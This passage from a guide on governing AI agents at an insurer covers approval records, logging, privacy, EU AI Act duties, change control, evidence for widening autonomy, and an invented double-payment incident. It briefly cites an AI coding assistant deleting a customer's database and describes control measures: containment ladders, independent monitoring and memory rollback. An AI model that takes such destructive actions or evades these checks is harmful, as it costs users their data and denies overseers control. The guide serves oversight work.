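|---|---|---|
| The request as shown | A copy of the approval screen, including the agent's explanation | The handler may have seen only a name and a sum |
| The evidence available | The claim, photographs, invoice and policy summary in that day's versions, and which of them she opened | Somebody may have changed the summary since |
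| The approver and her authority | Her name, role and limit, and the register entry behind them | A name doesn't show whether she could approve that sum that day |
| The version of the system | The model, instructions, tools, permissions and documents | A product can keep its name when the model changes |
| The action | €460 to the customer's verified account | The action may differ from the request |
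| The result | The bank's confirmation and any later complaint or correction | An approved payment can fail or go out twice |

Companies are most likely to lose the evidence. If the insurer overwrites the faulty summary with a corrected one, every handler who followed the original will look careless.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the report on managing the risks of agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. They want such records to tie each action to a particular agent, the person it acted for and the permission it had. The log would include inputs, tool calls, outcomes and the agent's written reasoning, along with the plans it rejected. An investigator should treat that reasoning as cautiously as the reasons X0PA's software gives for its rankings.

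As a simple test of its records, the insurer could ask someone from another department to take ten of them every three months and explain what the approver saw, why she was allowed to decide and what happened next. A record is incomplete if the tester has to ask the handler for any of this.

### How the record differs across the four deployments

Nobody approves individual replies from the chat service, so its record has to link each reply to what people did approve, such as the versions of the document and instructions it used. When the owner of the policy wording finds the error about slow leaks, she can list every conversation that used the summary. Without those links, somebody would have to search 10,000 transcripts a day for the word "leak", and would miss any customer who only wrote "damp".

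The code-hosting service already records each change the coding assistant makes and who reviewed it. It usually doesn't record the engineer's original request, the commands the assistant ran or the rule that let each command run without a person's approval. An investigator would need those commands after an accident like the deletion of the Replit customer's database.

The claims agent makes 800 payments a day that no handler approves individually. The director's grant authorizes them, so the log entry for each payment should record the number of that grant and the limit in force. If a request passes through several agents, Bengio and colleagues make the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the audit trail complete.

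For the underwriting adviser, the record should show whether the underwriter entered her own price before or after she saw the recommendation, and her reason for the final price. Without knowing the order, a reviewer can't tell whether she agreed with the recommendation or gave in to it.

### Privacy and the monitoring of staff

Good records create a second store of private information. A water-damage claim may include photographs of a claimant's bedroom and a letter about her illness. Bengio and colleagues note Google's warning that attackers may target logs because these can contain users' inputs and sensitive details of tool calls. The insurer can reduce this risk by recording a link to each photograph and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, instead of making another copy. It then has to keep the original for as long as it needs the record.

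EU privacy law prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, but disputes can start long after a chat ends. If the insurer deletes its chat transcripts after six months and the woman with the damp patch has kept a screenshot, she has the only evidence of what the service told her. The insurer should base the retention period on how long customers have to bring a claim, and delete any data that wouldn't help settle one sooner than that.

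The same records show how fast each handler works, when she pauses and how often she refuses. An investigator examining a disputed payment needs the handler's name, but a manager checking whether the quota is too high needs only the team's totals. The insurer could therefore give managers the totals, open one person's records only for a complaint, an incident or an audit, and record who viewed them.

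An insurer in the EU also has a legal reason for restraint. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. If the insurer bought an AI system to rank its handlers from the approval log, that system would be high-risk even though the claims agent isn't. Once the Act's duty to inform workers applies, the insurer would have to tell the handlers and their representatives before using the system.

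### The AI Act's rules on logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), the article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database checked, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

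For other high-risk systems, a provider could apparently comply even if its logs never name a reviewer. A company that wants to prove that a person actually made the decision should keep its own approval record.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial firms with governance duties under EU law keep the logs with the documents those laws already require. A company whose vendor stores the logs may not have them "under its control", so the contract should entitle the company to copies. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years. An investigator who arrives after two years may therefore find documents describing how the system was meant to work but no logs of what it did.

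These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and none of the insurer's four systems is on it. Six months is still a sensible minimum for the insurer.

### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident under the AI Act is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies one must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The provider then has to make the formal report under Article 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the latest dates:

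- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the company should record who first noticed it and when. Under the ordinary 15-day limit, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first.

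The provider must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An engineer's first instinct is to fix the fault, which may destroy evidence, so engineers should copy the logs and the faulty version before changing anything.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft in late September. According to the draft, the reports should let authorities act in time and make providers, and to some extent users, take responsibility for their systems (European Commission, 2025). Latham & Watkins says the draft includes a template and explains what makes an incident serious and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties under other EU laws. The law firm expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but it wrote before the Omnibus changed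 the Act's timetable. A company should check for a final version before basing a procedure on the draft.

The starting date is also not entirely clear. The Omnibus postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 73 is in a different chapter, so Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet, though I think that argument would be risky to rely on after somebody had been badly hurt.

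### Changes that should reopen an approval

An approval covers only the system as it was examined. After any of five kinds of change, the system should go back to whoever has the authority to widen its permissions, even if the deployment keeps the same name.

| Change | Example at the insurer | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor replaces the model behind the claims agent | All the test claims, and whether the agent still stops for approval |
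| Tool | The claims agent can now email claimants | Every route from a stranger's text to a payment |
| Data source | The adviser starts using a new flood map | Whether the map is accurate and who can alter it |
| User group | Brokers start using the customers' chat service | Questions worded as brokers word them, and what each broker may see |
| Purpose | The adviser starts to price life insurance | The legal classification and then everything else |

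A new user group is an easy change to overlook because the software stays the same. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money. With better models and oversight tools, it later did much better in Anthropic's offices. It also ran a machine in the head office of the Wall Street Journal, where it ordered live fish, handed out a PlayStation 5 for free and made a loss of more than $1,000. One trial in each place can't show exactly what made the difference, but approving the Journal installation based on the results at Anthropic would have been a mistake.

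The AI Act has similar triggers for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A deployer becomes the provider if it makes such a modification or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A deployer that had to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights must update that assessment if, for example, the system now affects different people.

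For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider describes at the first assessment don't count as substantial later. The insurer could similarly agree beforehand which changes need no new approval, such as correcting a telephone number in a document.

An agent's behavior can also change when nobody has modified the agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that if an agent carries information between sessions, it may stop behaving as it did when somebody approved it. They want monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports, and saved copies of its memory so that people can restore an earlier state.

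### How small changes add up

Suppose the director of claims approves the agent in January. In February the technical team rewrites two sentences of its instructions, and in March the vendor installs a slightly newer model. In April the agent gets an email tool so it can ask claimants for missing photographs, and in May somebody lets it read their replies. Each change saves time and passes a quick test against the previous version, but by June nobody has approved the combined result, which is an agent that can pay money and read messages from strangers.

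The error rate can creep up in the same way. If each of ten changes raises it by a tenth, a rate of 1% becomes

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%

A rise from 1% to 1.1% is far too small to show up in a few hundred test claims, so all ten changes would probably pass. Changes in wording need particular care, since Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in a prompt among the ways language models are unreliable. IMDA added advice on change management to its framework this year because a small change can have a large effect, especially in a complex system.

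Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act has a related weakness. In their view, its rules depend on people being able to draw a clear boundary around a system at launch and on the system's risks staying fairly stable afterwards, and agents don't fit that description well.

The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one approved in full. The head of risk could list all the differences since then and require a full review when the list reaches five entries or the grant expires, whichever comes first. Five is arbitrary, but without a limit every change will seem too small to justify a full review.

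### Widening autonomy on evidence

Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They say developers should base this on data about the agent's performance, and deployers should decide when to expand or restrict its autonomy. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus describes its findings as exploratory and doesn't quantify how much evidence is enough.

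Suppose the director of claims wants to raise the agent's threshold from €500 to €1,000. Its record on smaller claims is little evidence of how it would handle larger ones, so she needs to test it on claims between €500 and €1,000. The agent can record what it would pay on each claim before a handler decides. A second handler then assesses a random selection without seeing either answer. The director should write down beforehand how many claims the second handler will assess and what counts as an error, or she may be tempted to stop the test when the results look good.

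Say the agent makes no errors in 300 independent cases. By the formula used for sampling chat conversations, the highest error rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of cases. The director can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. At 800 payments a day, 1% would be eight wrong payments a day. If she had found one error in the 300, the limit would be about 1.6%.

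Even 300 cases without an error don't justify the higher threshold, because they only support an error rate of about 1%, the rate used to set the €500 threshold. If nothing else changes, a threshold of €1,000 requires a rate of 0.5% or lower, and showing this takes 598 cases without an error.

Reducing an agent's autonomy should require less evidence than expanding it. Bengio and colleagues describe an approach from Amazon Web Services in which systems automatically lose autonomy when the software detects a security event. At the insurer, the payment software could return the threshold to €500 after one serious error, and staff could discuss the change afterwards.

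### What the clean cases don't cover

This calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error. If she catches 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If she works from the same outdated summary as the agent, she will also mark about six wrong payments for slow leaks as correct.

The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred claims from one storm in one town, with invoices from the same four builders, are closer to a handful of independent cases than to 300. Drawing the claims over three months would be better. Reid and colleagues stress that reliability means succeeding consistently across repeated trials, so the team should also run some claims several times.

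Rare errors are a bigger problem, because the sum counts a €5 mistake and a €200,000 mistake equally. Suppose a fault that costs €200,000 occurs once in 10,000 payments. There is about a 97% chance that 300 cases would not include it, yet at 800 payments a day it would occur roughly every 12 days. Only hard limits and tests that deliberately try to cause the fault offer much protection.

The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. The director needs new cases when the model changes, and again in the first winter if she collected the original cases in summer. Some faults don't appear in any single case. A handler who checks one payment of €200 can find it correct without knowing that the agent has already made the same payment.

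### A batch paid twice

In this invented incident, the claims agent sends 120 payments of about €200 each to the payment software at 17:50 on a Friday. The software pays all of them, €24,000 in total, but a network fault blocks the confirmation. The agent logs the batch as failed and sends it again at 18:05 with new reference numbers.

The existing rules don't identify the second batch as a duplicate. Two payments of €200 on one claim still total less than €500, and the software is set to stop only a third payment to the same account in a week. After 80 more payments, the hour's total reaches the €40,000 cap and the software blocks the remaining 40. At one payment a second, those 80 payments take less than a minute and a half, and they give 80 claimants a total of €16,000 that they weren't owed.

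The software alerts the late shift that the agent has reached its cap. A handler opens five of the blocked payments and finds that the payment software already lists all five claims as paid. She could easily have assumed that a week of rain had caused a rush of claims, and asked for a higher cap. She is also partly lucky, because a batch of 80 payments could have gone out twice without reaching the cap, and the insurer might not have found out until it did its monthly accounts. The insurer should compare payments with claims every night.

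Any handler may stop the agent, even without knowing the cause of the problem. At 18:14 the handler blocks its account in the payment software. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder", designed at IBM, that runs from slowing an agent down to switching it off for good. The handler's block is somewhere in the middle, since the agent can still read and prepare new claims but can't pay them. The night duty manager calls the vendor to stop the agent from sending the batch a third time.

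The duty manager also freezes the queue, because payments waiting behind a blocked account could all go out when somebody unblocks it. She keeps the 40 blocked duplicates as evidence and marks them so that nobody can release them. An engineer copies the logs, the queue and the version details before anyone attempts a repair. The agent's log still lists the first batch as failed, so staff have to use the bank's records to work out who received what.

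**What happens to claimants.** By 14:00 on Saturday, about 660 small claims are waiting. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take 66 hours, so the handlers deal with the urgent ones, such as a family without heating, and can still send a plumber under the emergency rule. Everyone else gets a message saying that their claim is open and when to expect news.

The 80 people who received two payments did nothing wrong, and some will have spent the extra money. The director of claims decides how to ask for it back. Her letter should list both payments, apologise and offer time to repay. The insurer shouldn't deduct the money from a later claim without the customer's agreement. Fraudsters could easily imitate such a letter, so it should tell customers to check it by calling the number on their policy. The chat service also needs an approved answer to questions about the letters before they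 go out. If 70 of the 80 repay, the insurer loses €2,000.

**Who reports.** The handler writes down when she first suspected a fault, and the duty manager tells the director, the head of risk, and compliance that evening. The insurer doesn't have to report under Article 73, because paying home-insurance claims isn't a high-risk use. Compliance still has to check whether the incident counts as major under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has its own reporting rules for financial firms. The first deadline is a matter of hours, so the check can't wait until Monday. The vendor checks whether the same fault has affected its other customers.

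The director and the head of risk must both agree before anyone restarts the agent, and the engineer who made the repair can't sign for either of them. The engineer changes the payment software so that a repeated request keeps its original reference number, and a second payment of the same sum on the same claim needs a handler's approval. Just telling the agent never to pay twice would be a weak repair, because its log recorded the first batch as failed, so it wouldn't recognize the second as a duplicate. On a copy of the system, testers deliberately cut off the confirmation and check that each of the 120 payments goes out only once.

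The agent restarts at 14:00 on Saturday with half its usual hourly cap, €20,000. The waiting claims come to about €132,000 and new ones add about €6,700 an hour, so the backlog clears in

132,000 / (20,000 − 6,700) ≈ 10 hours

or around midnight. A cap of €10,000 would have seemed safer but would have kept some customers waiting for another day and more. Until the queue is empty, a handler compares each hour's payments with the bank's records. On Sunday the director and the head of risk review the results and decide whether to restore the old cap.

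They also discuss holding every batch for 30 minutes before the money leaves. If the cap counted payments as soon as the agent submitted them, the Friday alert would have come while staff could still cancel all 80 duplicates. Customers would get their money half an hour later, which few would notice.
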